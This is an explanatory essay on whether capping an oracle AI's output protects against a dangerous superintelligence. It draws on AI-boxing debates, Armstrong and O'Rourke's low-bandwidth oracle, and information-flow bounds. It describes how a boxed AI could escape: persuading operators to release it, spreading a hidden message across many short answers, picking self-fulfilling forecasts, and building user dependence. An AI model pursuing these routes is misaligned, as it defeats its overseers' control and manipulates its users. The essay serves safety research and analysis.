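# Does limiting the size of an AI's output protect against a dangerous AI?

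## What is an output limit, and what danger is it meant to contain?

An output limit is a cap on how much information an artificial intelligence (AI) may send out, in one answer or over time. Proponents of output limits want a way to use a very capable AI before anyone has reason to trust it. They usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which would presumably be as good at winning arguments as at designing machines.

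The everyday form of the proposal appears in *AI box question*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The writer grants that a superintelligence could do anything to a human through a text-only terminal, including persuading the human to let it out. The writer then suggests letting the human type anything but limiting the AI's replies to a short list, such as "yes", "no", "maybe" or "the first option", and asks how that could still present a risk.

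The replies mostly give reasons to think that an output limit would be impractical, or that nobody would bother with one. One respondent accepts that the scheme might work in theory, but doubts that anybody could do much good with so little access to the AI. They add that developers have to debug a system while they build it, which takes far more than a few outputs, and that other people may steal the technology and run it without the limit. Another respondent doubts that boxing is still up for debate, since people are eager to give current systems full access to the web. Neither respondent explains what harm an AI could still do if it really could return only one item from a short list.

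An *oracle* is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. A *predictor* is an AI whose answers are forecasts of what will happen or of what data will look like. Altair's *Computation Hazards* (2012), a summary of forum discussions on the dangers of very large computations, treats oracles as the broader class, because one can also ask an oracle for a prediction. *Containment*, which much of the literature calls "boxing", covers all measures that restrict what an AI can reach or affect, whatever its aims, such as sealing the room or leaving out the network cable. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly boxed AI still affects the world through its answers. An output limit addresses this remaining influence by restricting the size of those answers.

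This opening is measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in a choice between two options. Each further bit doubles the number of possible answers, so *n* bits distinguish 2^*n* answers. One bit gives 2 answers, 5 bits give 32, and 10 bits give 1,024. A choice from a list of *m* answers carries at most log₂ *m* bits, so the six replies in the forum post carry at most about 2.6 bits per question.

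### What exactly the limit restricts

An output limit can mean a cap on the length of one answer, the number of answers, or the AI's total output over time. In practice, these caps protect against different things, even though they look arithmetically interchangeable.

Under a cap on length, the AI can write any message that fits. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the operators estimate *K*, the size of the smallest message that could do harm, and allow only messages shorter than *K*. If the limit is 5 bits, a person can carefully consider all 32 possible messages beforehand. A limit of 40 bits, or five characters of ordinary text, allows more than a trillion messages, which is too many for anyone to inspect, so safety depends entirely on whether the estimate of *K* was right.

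A cap on the number of permitted answers lets people inspect every answer in advance. Humans write the list, and the AI only picks an item from it. The items can be any length. If the list holds two treatment plans of 300 pages each, the AI's choice still conveys a single bit, and the doctors receive only text that people have already read. This is the idea behind the low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a small set fixed in advance. The inspection must also cover what the answers refer to. If the question is which of two chemical compounds to manufacture, "the first option" is a harmless phrase, but someone needs to check the compounds themselves. The number of bits reflects only how many options the AI has, so even a one-bit choice can have large consequences.

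Limiting the size of each answer does not limit the total. A hundred yes-or-no answers are 100 bits, enough to pick out one sequence from about 10^30, although no single reply is longer than a word. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the other 5. Each half would be a message they consider safe, but together the halves would form a 10-bit message that nobody has vetted. The same can happen with a single oracle whose goal depends on the combined effect of a series of its answers. A cap per answer therefore gives little protection unless something also stops the answers from adding up to a longer message.

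### How an output does harm

A commenter under *Computation Hazards* wrote that a "dangerous algorithm" could probably do "some serious damage with under a gigabyte of output", and concluded that staying below a gigabyte protects nobody. The commenter had misunderstood Altair, who was discussing programs that simulate people in such detail that the simulated people might suffer. That harm occurs inside the computer, so no output limit would prevent it. The commenter's point about output is still plausible, but it is weak against the strict form of the proposal, because a gigabyte is eight billion bits and the forum post proposed allowing fewer than three at a time. Whether so little output could do serious damage depends on how the damage comes about, and there are three quite different ways it could.

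The AI may have aims of its own and choose the answers that serve them. Armstrong and O'Rourke base their model on this case. Their oracle is a reward-maximising system of arbitrarily high intelligence that gets its greatest possible reward for escaping, and they assume that at least one of its available outputs would eventually lead people to release it. The oracle therefore always chooses such an output if it can. A limit helps by removing that option. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic because nobody knows what aims a future system would have or how easily its answers would manipulate people. Armstrong and O'Rourke reason that a design that is safe in the worst case will also be safe in milder ones.

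An AI might also acquire aims that nobody gave it. Altair describes a predictor that has no goals itself but has to model a world full of agents, which choose actions for their consequences. If it simulates a sufficiently powerful agent, that agent might distort the predictor's output so that people act on the forecast and let the agent out. This is speculation, and Altair doesn't explain how a simulated agent would gain control of the output. But it shows why we can't infer much about a system's aims from a label such as "mere predictor".

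An AI with no aims beyond accuracy can still do harm, because its forecasts change events. The early forum post *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* took the opposite view, that a good sequence predictor would be very useful and "not dangerous in itself". But Altair points out that people will hear a forecast and react to it. To be right, the predictor must avoid any forecast that would provoke people into falsifying it, and choose one that would come true once announced. There may be several of these, and the demand for accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one people would like best. Whatever determines the choice also determines what happens, so Altair counts this as a form of control over the user.

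Such a forecast is a *self-fulfilling prediction*. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle names the share likely to rise most, and investors who hear the name bid up the price. The oracle does this without lying, and by naming only one company from a list. *Contest*, a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, concedes that an answer from a short list is still a self-fulfilling prediction. It claims only that having few possible answers leaves less room for manipulation. That seems right, but an oracle limited to a list of ten companies can still make ten different announcements, and if one of them would start a panic, the limit does not prevent the oracle from making it.

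The remaining route is a *payload*, an output that is harmful in itself, such as a program that does damage when somebody runs it, a secret key, or a copy of an AI model. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* mentions brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills", where people build a device because it works, without understanding the part of the design that does harm. A program of 1,000 bytes needs 8,000 bits, so it cannot fit in a ten-bit output unless the recipient already holds most of it. It can still be sent in pieces if the channel stays open long enough and somebody or something outside puts them together, so the limit that matters against payloads is the one on total output.

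These routes can combine. An AI with aims of its own might pursue them through a well-chosen forecast or a poisoned design. It still helps to consider the routes separately, because evidence that a limit blocks one is little evidence that it blocks the others. The forum post's short list looks strong against payloads, which may need thousands of bits, but much weaker against a forecast that needs only one word.

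### From confined programs to boxed AI

The idea of counting the bits that escape is much older than the worry about superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973), a computer scientist at Xerox, considered a customer who must give confidential data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. He called this the confinement problem and listed possible leaks. Some were ordinary, such as a file that the owner could read later. Another was the bill, which the owner has to see and in which the program could encode information. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. He also gave the name covert channels to paths that carry information out of a system although nobody designed them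 to do so. A customer who can accept some leakage, he noted, may find it easier to limit the capacity of these channels than to close them.

That compromise is an early form of the output limit, and it suited Lampson's problem. His customer fears losing a secret, and the loss usually grows with the number of bits leaked, so ten bits of a payroll file are worth little to anybody. Lampson deliberately set aside the other way a program can harm its user, which is to "not perform as advertised". He saw no general technical solution to that short of certifying the program, though he took some comfort that incorrect outputs at least give the customer evidence for a claim. With an oracle, this second kind of harm becomes the main danger. It comes through the answer the user asked for, which may not look incorrect, and after a release or a catastrophe there may be nobody to claim against.

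The later debate about boxing was mainly about persuasion. Beginning in March 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, played a boxed AI in private text chats. The other players had to listen for at least two hours but could refuse to release him. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that he won three games out of five, but he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

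If free conversation is the weak point, an obvious remedy is to allow less of it. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered this remedy in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), a long analysis of how to control and use an oracle. Its shorter companion, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, sorts the same methods into capability control, which restricts what the AI can physically do, know or send; motivational control, which works on what the AI is trying to achieve; and checks and balances, which are meant to catch bad behaviour early. An output limit is a form of capability control, as are the bunker and the explosives.

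The companion paper gives guarded support to restricting answers. It calls throttling the oracle's output "very useful", and its example is an oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would need considerably longer to mount a successful attack by persuasion. A rough calculation gives a sense of the delay. Three possible answers carry about 1.6 bits. At ten questions a day the oracle sends some 16 bits daily, so a hidden message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, would take about seven weeks, and somebody would have to notice that the answers spelled anything. The companion paper also considers letting the oracle give the first three significant figures of a probability. There are 900 such strings of digits, or just under 10 bits per answer, so the same message would take little more than a week. However, the paper notes that people need to ask fewer follow-up questions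 when answers are richer, so the total output might rise by less than the figure per answer suggests.

Two of the companion paper's reservations apply directly to the forum proposal. First, each further question gives the oracle another opportunity to pass on a secret message, so the limit protects less the more the oracle is used. Second, a limit does not stop the oracle from manipulating people through the contents of its answers and steering human development where it chooses. If its users habitually follow its recommendations, it can do this without hidden messages or clever prose. The paper accordingly predicts minor gains from further study of capability control, on the grounds that people already have a good idea of what to do there, and identifies motivational control as the main area for improvement. It reports no experiment on restricted answers and gives no figure for how much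 harm a given number of bits allows.

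## How is an oracle with few permitted answers supposed to be safe?

Armstrong and O'Rorke propose a specific design for restricting an oracle's answers and argue that it should work. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only give answers from a fixed list, *L*. The argument assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward for the current *episode*, but not that it is friendly or honest. An episode consists of one question, one answer and one reward.

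### Removing the answer that leads to escape

The worst-case oracle takes any chance to escape, because release brings it the greatest possible reward, say 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An honest answer to a hard question might earn it only 0.8 on average, since even a superintelligence cannot be sure how events will turn out. If the oracle can send any text, it will send one that gets people to release it. A more intelligent oracle makes the problem worse because it is better at finding such a text.

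Now suppose the operators restrict the oracle to a list of answers, none of which leads to its release. It can no longer get a reward of 1 by escaping, so its best option is to earn 0.8 by answering honestly. The oracle would still escape if it could, but its pursuit of reward now gives it a reason to answer well. The main attraction of this design is that the operators only need to know what is on the list, not what the oracle is planning.

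*Oracle paper*, the forum post in which Armstrong announced the work, describes the same problem in terms of cryptography. Alice asks the oracle questions, and an eavesdropper, Eve, hears the answers. Eve stands for anyone or anything outside that would reward the oracle in full for a secret key. If the key is 20 bits long and Alice allows only ten answers, one answer still leaves Eve with more than 100,000 possible keys. Armstrong and O'Rorke assume that Eve must be almost certain of the key, so one answer is worthless to her. That assumption matters because an outsider who could try 100,000 keys would find the answer useful.

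### Two ways to make the list

The operators can list the permitted answers and read each one, or they can estimate *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allow anything shorter. Relying on *K* takes no reading and permits far more answers. If *K* is 20 bits, about a million messages are shorter, and all of them are safe by definition.

But if the operators estimate 20 bits and the true figure is 15, the list contains at least one message that frees the oracle, and in this worst-case model the oracle will find and send it the first time anyone asks a question. An estimate that is too low only rules out some useful answers. Sensible operators would therefore choose a low figure, but nobody has a method for measuring *K*, so they can't know whether the figure is low enough.

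Experiments on persuasion don't help much here. If we take Yudkowsky's text chats at face value, a long conversation can persuade some people to release a boxed AI. Four thousand words of text come to roughly 190,000 bits, so a successful conversation of that length would show that *K* is at most 190,000 for that person. But the operators need a lower bound on *K*, a length below which no message works. Failed attempts by humans can't establish one, because a far better persuader might succeed with a message of the same length.

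*K* also depends on who receives the message. Three bits are enough if an accomplice has already prepared eight plans and only needs to know which one to carry out.

### Rewarding a stock pick

Armstrong and O'Rorke illustrate the design with an oracle that picks stocks. People give it a list of stocks, it names one, and they wait to see how all of them perform. They then rank the stocks and give the oracle the reward

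R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of stocks on the list and *r* is the rank that the chosen stock achieves, with 1 for the best performer. With five stocks, the oracle gets 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if it comes second, 0.5 for third place, 0.25 for fourth and nothing for last. A random choice earns 0.5 on average.

An oracle with this reward doesn't always name the stock most likely to win. Suppose stock A has a 60% chance of coming first and a 40% chance of coming last, while stock B is certain to come second. The average reward is 0.6 for naming A and 0.75 for naming B, so the oracle names B. Investors who want the most likely winner would need a different reward, such as 1 for first place and 0 for any other. The formula also gives the same reward for a winner that triples in price as for one that rises by 1%, so the oracle has no reason to look for extreme outcomes.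 It can still increase its reward by naming a stock that will rise because people hear its name.

The protection comes from the list of permitted answers. A choice among five stocks carries at most 2.3 bits, and presumably none of the five names would lead anyone to open the box. The formula does nothing to prevent escape, since 0.75 is still less than 1.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also trained a small neural network to choose the most profitable of 14 imaginary companies drawn at random from a set of 26. The network learned the task but did worse when a company's profit depended on the forecast. This shows that developers can train a predictor to answer from a list. It tells us little about whether the method is safe, because a network with one hidden layer of 128 units is too simple to plan an escape.

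### Why the reward must end with the episode

An oracle whose objective includes later rewards can gain by sending a dangerous message in pieces. Suppose the shortest such message is 20 bits long. At 2.3 bits per answer, nine stock picks can encode it. If an honest pick earns an average reward of 0.9 and a pick that serves as code earns 0.5, the oracle loses 3.6 in total over the nine picks. Once free, it gets 1 per question instead of 0.9, so it recovers the loss after another 36 questions. An oracle that predicts thousands of questions would therefore accept the loss, but one that maximizes only today's reward would not, because today's answer cannot free it.

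An oracle that cares only slightly about future rewards is less dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest asking it questions for which the honest answer earns almost the full reward and any other answer earns much less. If all future rewards together are worth at most 0.1 to the oracle, it won't give up 0.4 now by answering dishonestly. They also advise against questions with several close candidates for the best answer. If naming the second-best stock earns only 0.02 less than naming the best, the oracle can send one bit of information by choosing between the two, while losing almost no reward.

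The timing of the reward also explains why the stock picker must choose its answer from a list. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical AI that shares a sealed room with its operator. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends first, and the AI gets no reward for the remaining steps. Nothing it says can affect the outside world in time to change its reward for that episode, so it has no reason to manipulate events outside and can be allowed to write ordinary text. The stock picker's episode must instead continue until the market has ranked the stocks, and in the meantime people outside act on its answer. If it could write freely, a persuasive message might get it released before the reward was due.

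Even in the sealed room, the AI must also believe that influencing the outside world can't increase its reward. Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI that considers whether it could trick the operator into starting a process that later tampers with the computer's record of its reward. They address this by making the AI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode, assuming that modelling outside events takes extra memory. They prove that if this preference is strong enough, the AI will probably eventually ignore any influence it could have outside the room. But the proof depends on that assumption, and their algorithm needs far too much computation to run. The stock picker would have the same problem, since it might also expect that its reward could be changed later.

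### Training an oracle to ignore the future

Rewarding an oracle one episode at a time doesn't guarantee that it will pursue only the current episode's reward. In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, a reader asks whether Armstrong is just assuming that the AI will "play nice". Armstrong replies that people give the oracle its reward function, so they can in theory define the reward to end with the episode and train the oracle accordingly. That is a good answer if the oracle pursues exactly the reward that people wrote down.

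A commenter under *Contest* doubts that training can guarantee this. A system that cares only about its own reward and one that cares equally about the rewards of its copies could behave almost identically in training. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network to improve its score, does not distinguish between a system with aims for one episode and one with aims across many if they score the same. Another commenter objects more broadly to reasoning from incentives. Manipulation may not help a system earn the intended reward, but it doesn't follow that training will find a system that never manipulates. There must also be a reason why training would find a safe system rather than another that scores equally well.

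The training procedure can also bring back incentives that the reward was meant to exclude. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it, even with enough capacity and experience. A myopic algorithm, which optimises only for immediate results, can hide an incentive to influence the future, but an outer loop of training may reveal it. In population-based training, for example, developers train many versions of a system side by side and copy the more successful ones. Each version may optimise only for immediate results, but the selection can favour versions whose early answers made later questions easier. Operators who want an episodic oracle therefore have to examine both how they reward each answer and how they choose between versions.

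I would not treat any of this as proof that training an episodic oracle is impossible.

The safety argument assumes an oracle that won't spread a longer message across several answers. Developers might find training methods that reliably produce such an oracle, but the list of permitted answers can't replace them, because a short answer can always be one part of a longer message.

### Harm without escape

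The model counts only escape as harm. An oracle could satisfy it perfectly and still choose an answer that turns out badly for everyone.

One entry under *Contest* proposes that people write a list of possible actions, ask the oracle which will have the best consequences, carry out its choice and reward it later according to the results. A commenter points out a risk if a hostile AI is about to appear somewhere else and one action on the list would lead people to stop it. The oracle may get more reward by recommending a different action, because the hostile AI could then take control and give the oracle its full reward. This could happen even if the oracle never leaves its box and every action looks harmless to the people who wrote the list. The scenario is far-fetched, since the oracle would have to predict both that the hostile AI will appear and that it will give the reward. But it does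 show that people can read an answer without knowing what will happen when they act on it.

A more ordinary harm is that people come to rely on the oracle too much. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) measures harm as lost control, meaning a fall in what a person can still secure for themselves whatever the AI advises. In its smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task they value and an easy alternative. The AI can send only three kinds of message, or about 1.6 bits per round: the most helpful answer, a slightly less helpful one that makes the person more dependent, or a repeat of what the person was going to do anyway. The AI's reward is the person's approval, which rises as the person becomes more dependent.

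With Oberman's numbers, the first dependence-building message lowers the approval the AI receives by 0.1. It also raises the share of choices in which the person follows the advice from 0 to 1%, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. If the AI values each round 5% less than the one before, those gains add up to about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 in a session of 16, so building dependence is worthwhile only in the longer session. If the relationship never ended and the person's reliance never faded, the formula implies that the AI would send 64 such messages in a row, until the person followed its advice in about 47% of choices.

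The threshold comes from illustrative numbers, not data about real users. Still, the example is a problem for the escape model, because a person can lose nearly half their control to an AI that has three messages and stays in its box. It also supports Armstrong and O'Rorke's insistence on short episodes, since an oracle that cares only about one answer has no reason to make the person depend on it later. But Oberman assumes that a reset between sessions returns the person's reliance to a set level, which is zero in this example. People remember good advice, so their reliance may survive even if the operators erase the AI's memory. A reset also does not repair harm the person has already suffered.

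### Which lists can people check?

Armstrong and O'Rorke consider it highly likely that an oracle is safe if it can answer only yes or no, but they don't prove it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) also includes yes-or-no answers among the ways to control an oracle. The claim is plausible, since one word leaves no room for an argument. However, a one-word answer can still be dangerous if the question proposes a dangerous action. If the operators ask whether it is safe to connect the oracle to the internet and intend to follow its advice, "yes" is enough to free it.

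Longer lists soon become impossible to inspect. At one minute per answer, a person can read 32 answers in about half an hour, but a million would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. *Contest* includes an example with a list that long, choosing between a million projects to fund. One entry involves asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress, with any coordinates on Earth as a possible answer. At a resolution of ten metres, that is about five trillion locations.

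Software can check sets of outputs that are too large for people to read, but only for certain properties. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) deals with the software that turns an AI's outputs into actions. It lets the AI return any action of a permitted type and uses Dafny, a program-checking language, to prove that the software obeys a fixed policy whichever action the AI returns. As with the list *L*, the guarantee doesn't depend on the AI's aims. Such a proof could rule out unauthorised network connections or file deletion. It cannot establish that a text is truthful, and it covers only effects that pass through the software being checked. It would therefore be of little help in judging whether a sentence might persuade an operator to open the box.

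The strongest part of Armstrong and O'Rorke's design is a short list of answers that people have read in full, each with a harmless consequence. This does not depend on an estimate of *K*. The operators decide beforehand what they will do for each answer, and they ask the question only if they would accept all of those actions. A choice between five research teams could meet this standard if the operators had examined all five and were content to fund any of them. A choice between five changes to a power station's control software would meet it only if engineers understood each change well enough to install it without the oracle's advice.

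## How much harm can a chosen answer of a given length do?

People can read every answer on a short list and still not foresee what each one will lead to, but they may be able to judge how often an answer picked at random would do serious harm. If that would happen very rarely and the AI has few answers to choose from, a short calculation gives a limit on how much worse than random selection even a hostile AI can do.

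### Comparing the worst answer with a random one

Let *h*(*o*, *w*) be the harm that follows when the AI gives answer *o*, people act on it, and the world is in state *w*. The state includes facts the AI may know but its operators don't, such as which of two drugs is poisonous. Harm is never negative. An output limit of *n* bits allows 2^*n* answers.

*Baseline harm* is the expected harm if somebody drew the answer at random from the permitted answers and people then acted on it. In a particular state *w*, a random answer does this much harm on average:

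average harm in state *w* = (sum of *h*(*o*, *w*) over all answers *o*) / 2^*n*

The baseline harm *B* is the average of this figure over all possible states, weighted by how likely each state is.

Now suppose that a hostile AI knows the state exactly and always gives the most harmful answer. Since no answer has negative harm, the harm of the worst answer can't exceed the harm of all the answers added together. That sum is 2^*n* times the average harm in state *w*. This is true in every state, so it is also true on average:

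expected harm from the worst choice ≤ 2^*n* × *B*

In the two-drug case, choosing by lottery poisons the patient half the time, and a hostile AI poisons the patient every time. The AI's one-bit answer doubles the harm, which is the most the bound allows. The AI can reach the bound only if, in each state, a single answer does all the harm. If four answers would do harm of 0, 0, 8 and 0, the lottery averages 2 and the AI can do 8. If all four would do harm of 2, the AI can do no worse than the lottery.

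The formula's limit on harm holds however intelligent the AI is, because the derivation already assumes an AI that knows everything. One that knows less will sometimes pick a less harmful answer by mistake. The same arithmetic limits how much better a helpful answer can be than one drawn at random.

### What the bound permits

If the only harm that matters is a catastrophe, *h* can be 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 when it doesn't. The baseline is then the probability that a random answer leads to catastrophe. For each of three baselines, the table gives the highest probability of catastrophe that the bound allows. "No protection" means that the formula gives more than 1, so the bound doesn't rule out a 100% chance of catastrophe.

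| Output limit | Permitted answers | Baseline 10^-12 | Baseline 10^-6 | Baseline 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 2 × 10^-12 | 2 × 10^-6 | 1 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 10^-9 | 10^-3 | No protection |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 10^-6 | No protection | No protection |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | 10^-3 | No protection | No protection |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | No protection | No protection | No protection |

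With a baseline of one in a trillion, 30 bits keep the risk to about one in a thousand, but 40 bits give no protection. Operators who accept a risk of one in a million could allow 19 bits.

A 30-bit answer is a choice from a list of about a billion. If the average risk per answer is one in a trillion, the chance that the list contains any fatal answer is at most about one in a thousand. A hostile AI that knows everything will find a fatal answer if the list contains one, but can do nothing otherwise. The baseline therefore has to be the average risk for the list that the operators actually use. They can't measure it for a list of two answers and apply it to a list of a billion, because the longer list may include far more dangerous material.

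A small error in a limit set this way doesn't remove all protection, as it can when the limit is based on an estimate of Armstrong and O'Rourke's *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message. Each additional bit only doubles the permitted risk. If the operators have underestimated the baseline by a factor of 1,000, removing about ten bits restores the level of risk they intended.

But the baseline may be high. Suppose the permitted answers are "yes" and "no", and "yes" launches a missile. A coin toss would launch it half the time, so even a one-bit answer is too dangerous to allow. Less obvious cases can have the same baseline. An AI might choose between two reputable database programs, one of which has a default password that most users never change. Either choice looks ordinary, but a coin toss would leave the system open to attack half the time.

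The bound is useless for free text. Five hundred characters at 8 bits each are 4,000 bits, which gives a multiplier of about 10^1204. Almost every random string of that length is harmless gibberish, but nobody could show that the baseline risk is small enough to offset that multiplier.

### The same argument without a hostile AI

The derivation needs only a set of possible outputs and a chance that each would go wrong. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses it to deal with overfitting, which means treating a chance pattern in a set of data as a real one. An analyst gets a first result from some data and uses it to choose the next test to run on the same data. Any test chosen in advance would mislead the analyst with probability at most β, but the first result might lead the analyst to choose the very test that is misleading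 on this data. If the first result is *k* bits long, it can lead to at most 2^*k* different tests, so the probability of being misled is at most 2^*k* × β.

Nobody in this example intends harm. A short result protects well because it can depend on the data in only a few ways, whatever the reason for the dependence. The bound on an oracle likewise covers an AI that picks a harmful answer as a by-product of some other aim.

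Dwork and colleagues also show that the factors multiply when several outputs come in sequence. For the two 5-bit answers that combine into one message, the factor is 32 × 32, or 1,024, and the baseline must be the harm from a random pair. Even if a random single answer does no harm, one dangerous pair in 1,024 makes the baseline for pairs about 0.001, and an AI that controls both answers can send that pair every time.

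### The miracle theorem

Researchers in *quantitative information flow*, the study of how much a program's outputs reveal about its secrets, reached the same factor by asking how much an output helps an attacker. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) uses a definition of the attacker's gain general enough to cover guessing the whole secret, part of it, a value close to it, or the right value within a certain number of tries.

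Before seeing any output, the attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain. After seeing the output, the attacker can pick a better one. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) restates the "miracle" theorem, which limits the ratio of the second expected gain to the first. Whatever the attacker already knows or wants, this ratio can't exceed a number that depends only on the system. If the system involves no chance, that number is how many different outputs it can produce. An output of *n* bits can therefore multiply the attacker's expected gain by at most 2^*n*.

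The reason is nearly the same as before. Each of the 2^*n* outputs leads the attacker to one guess. The attacker could have made any of those guesses without the output, and none would have earned more on average than the best uninformed guess. Even if the output always leads the attacker to the best of these guesses, the attacker's average earnings can't exceed the sum of what each guess would have earned on average without it.

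The miracle theorem compares an informed attacker with the same attacker acting without information, whereas baseline harm compares the AI's choice with a lottery. This makes the theorem useful when someone outside is working with the AI. If the eavesdropper Eve hears one of ten permitted answers, her chance of guessing the key rises at most tenfold, even if she responds to each answer in whatever way does the most damage. The drawback is a higher baseline, because a determined saboteur without information can usually expect to do more harm than a lottery.

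An answer can leak information about things that the AI's question never mentioned. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) describes a user who has the same password on two accounts and must change it on one of them. There are only three possible passwords, and a bystander glimpses something that rules out one of them as the new password. Because the new password must differ from the old one, the bystander's chance of guessing the old password rises from one in three to one in two. The old password still works on the second account, although the program that changed the password never touched that account. The paper proves that the system's capacity limits such indirect leaks too. For an oracle, this means that an *n*-bit answer about share prices can help somebody commit an unrelated crime, but it can multiply their chance of success by at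 most 2^*n*.

The bound requires that harm never be negative, so operators can't subtract the benefits of good answers before they apply it. If one of two answers does harm of 100 and the other brings a benefit of 100, the average is zero, but a hostile AI can still do harm of 100. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, likewise prove their upper bound for gains that are never negative.

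The average must also be the ordinary mean. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) shows that other kinds of average can give a larger factor. Suppose one of two answers does harm of 1 and the other does none. If an analyst averages the square roots of the harms and then squares the result, the lottery scores 1/4 and the hostile AI scores 1, so one bit multiplies the score by four instead of two.

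### Why a low average is not enough

The bound applies to a strict cap on the number of possible outputs. Limiting the average amount of information gives much weaker protection. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the classic example of a system that reveals a whole 64-bit secret key one time in eight and otherwise reveals essentially nothing. An attacker gets the key one time in eight, when an unaided guess would succeed about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Yet the system leaks about 8 bits on average, so by the usual measure of information the attacker remains seven-eighths as uncertain as before, and the system appears "largely secure", as Mestel puts it.

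*Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) compares this with a program that always reveals all but the last three bits of a 64-bit key. That program leaks 61 bits on average, nearly eight times as much, but the attacker must still guess three bits, so the chance of success is again one in eight. Smith's alternative measure, *min-entropy leakage*, is the number of times the attacker's chance of guessing correctly has doubled. It is about 61 bits for both programs, which describes the danger to the key much better.

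A formula from Dwork and colleagues shows how much a strict limit and an average limit can differ for a rare catastrophe. If the baseline probability is 10^-12, a strict limit of one bit keeps the risk to 2 × 10^-12. If the AI must only average one bit, the risk can reach about 1.25%. The AI could stay silent in 79 episodes out of 80 and, in the remaining one, send a 40-bit message, which is long enough to pick out one fatal answer among a trillion. Counting both the message and the choice to stay silent, it would use only about 0.6 bits per episode, so an operator who checks only the monthly average would see nothing wrong.

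### What a password can unlock

A bit of knowledge can add more than one bit of control. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender first supplies the correct 50-bit password. If we measure the sender's control by the number of message bits that arrive, learning the password adds about a million bits of control.

A sender who has to guess the 50-bit password succeeds with probability 2^-50, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through. If the sender knows the password, all million bits get through, so knowing those 50 bits adds almost a million bits of control.

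Each of the password's 50 bits that the sender learns doubles the average number of bits that get through, so the last few bits account for most of the increase. Learning the first bit raises the average from about one billionth of a bit to two billionths. With 49 bits known, the sender guesses the password correctly half the time and gets 500,000 bits through on average. Learning the last bit adds another 500,000, bringing the total to a million.

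The bound allows exactly this, because it limits the multiplier to 2^50 but not the absolute increase. If an oracle could send an accomplice only 30 bits of the password, the accomplice would still have about a million possibilities for the remaining 20 bits, and a single guess would let through about one bit on average. If the accomplice already knew 49 bits, a one-bit answer would be enough to open the channel for certain.

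*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) makes the same distinction with an example of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program picks one user at random and reveals that user's password. For an attacker who wants the complete set of passwords, this raises the chance of success from 2^-10000 to 2^-9990, which is still effectively zero. For an attacker who wants just one password, no matter whose, it raises the chance from about one in a thousand to certainty. The chance is multiplied by 1,024 in both cases, so judging how serious a leak is also requires knowing the attacker's chance of success before it.

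The example also shows that the number of outputs can overstate the danger. The program names one of 1,000 users and one of 1,024 passwords, so it has about a million possible outputs. The multiplier is only 1,024 because the program picks the user at random, and that choice carries no information about the passwords. Random choice that the AI can't influence lowers the bound in the same way, and a similar bound applies to quantilizers, which pick at random from the better options.

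So there is no fixed amount of harm per bit. To know whether ten bits are safe, an operator has to look at what they are connected to, such as missiles, bank accounts or people waiting for instructions.

### What the operators have to know

To use the bound, the operators must count every output that the AI can choose. Fischer proposed a way to use an untrusted oracle, and a commenter replied that an oracle can also send a signal by refusing to answer. If it can say "yes", say "no" or stay silent, it has three outputs. Over 20 questions, that makes about 3.5 billion possible sequences, compared with about a million if the operators count only "yes" and "no". With a baseline of 10^-12 for a random sequence, the correct bound is about 3.5 in a thousand, while the mistaken count would give one in a million.

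Counting whole sequences can also show that a system is safer than it looks. Mestel proves that the total information sent by a system with no randomness and a fixed, finite number of internal states can grow either in proportion to time or only in proportion to the logarithm of time. An oracle that answers one yes-or-no question a day belongs to the first group and can send 1,000 bits in 1,000 days. An alarm that can sound only once belongs to the second. It can sound on any of the 1,000 days or not at all, which makes 1,001 possible histories, or about 10 bits. Mestel calls linear growth dangerous and logarithmic growth safe, and he gives an efficient method for telling which a system has. Even 10 bits multiply the risk by about a thousand, so whether logarithmic growth is safe still depends on the baseline risk.

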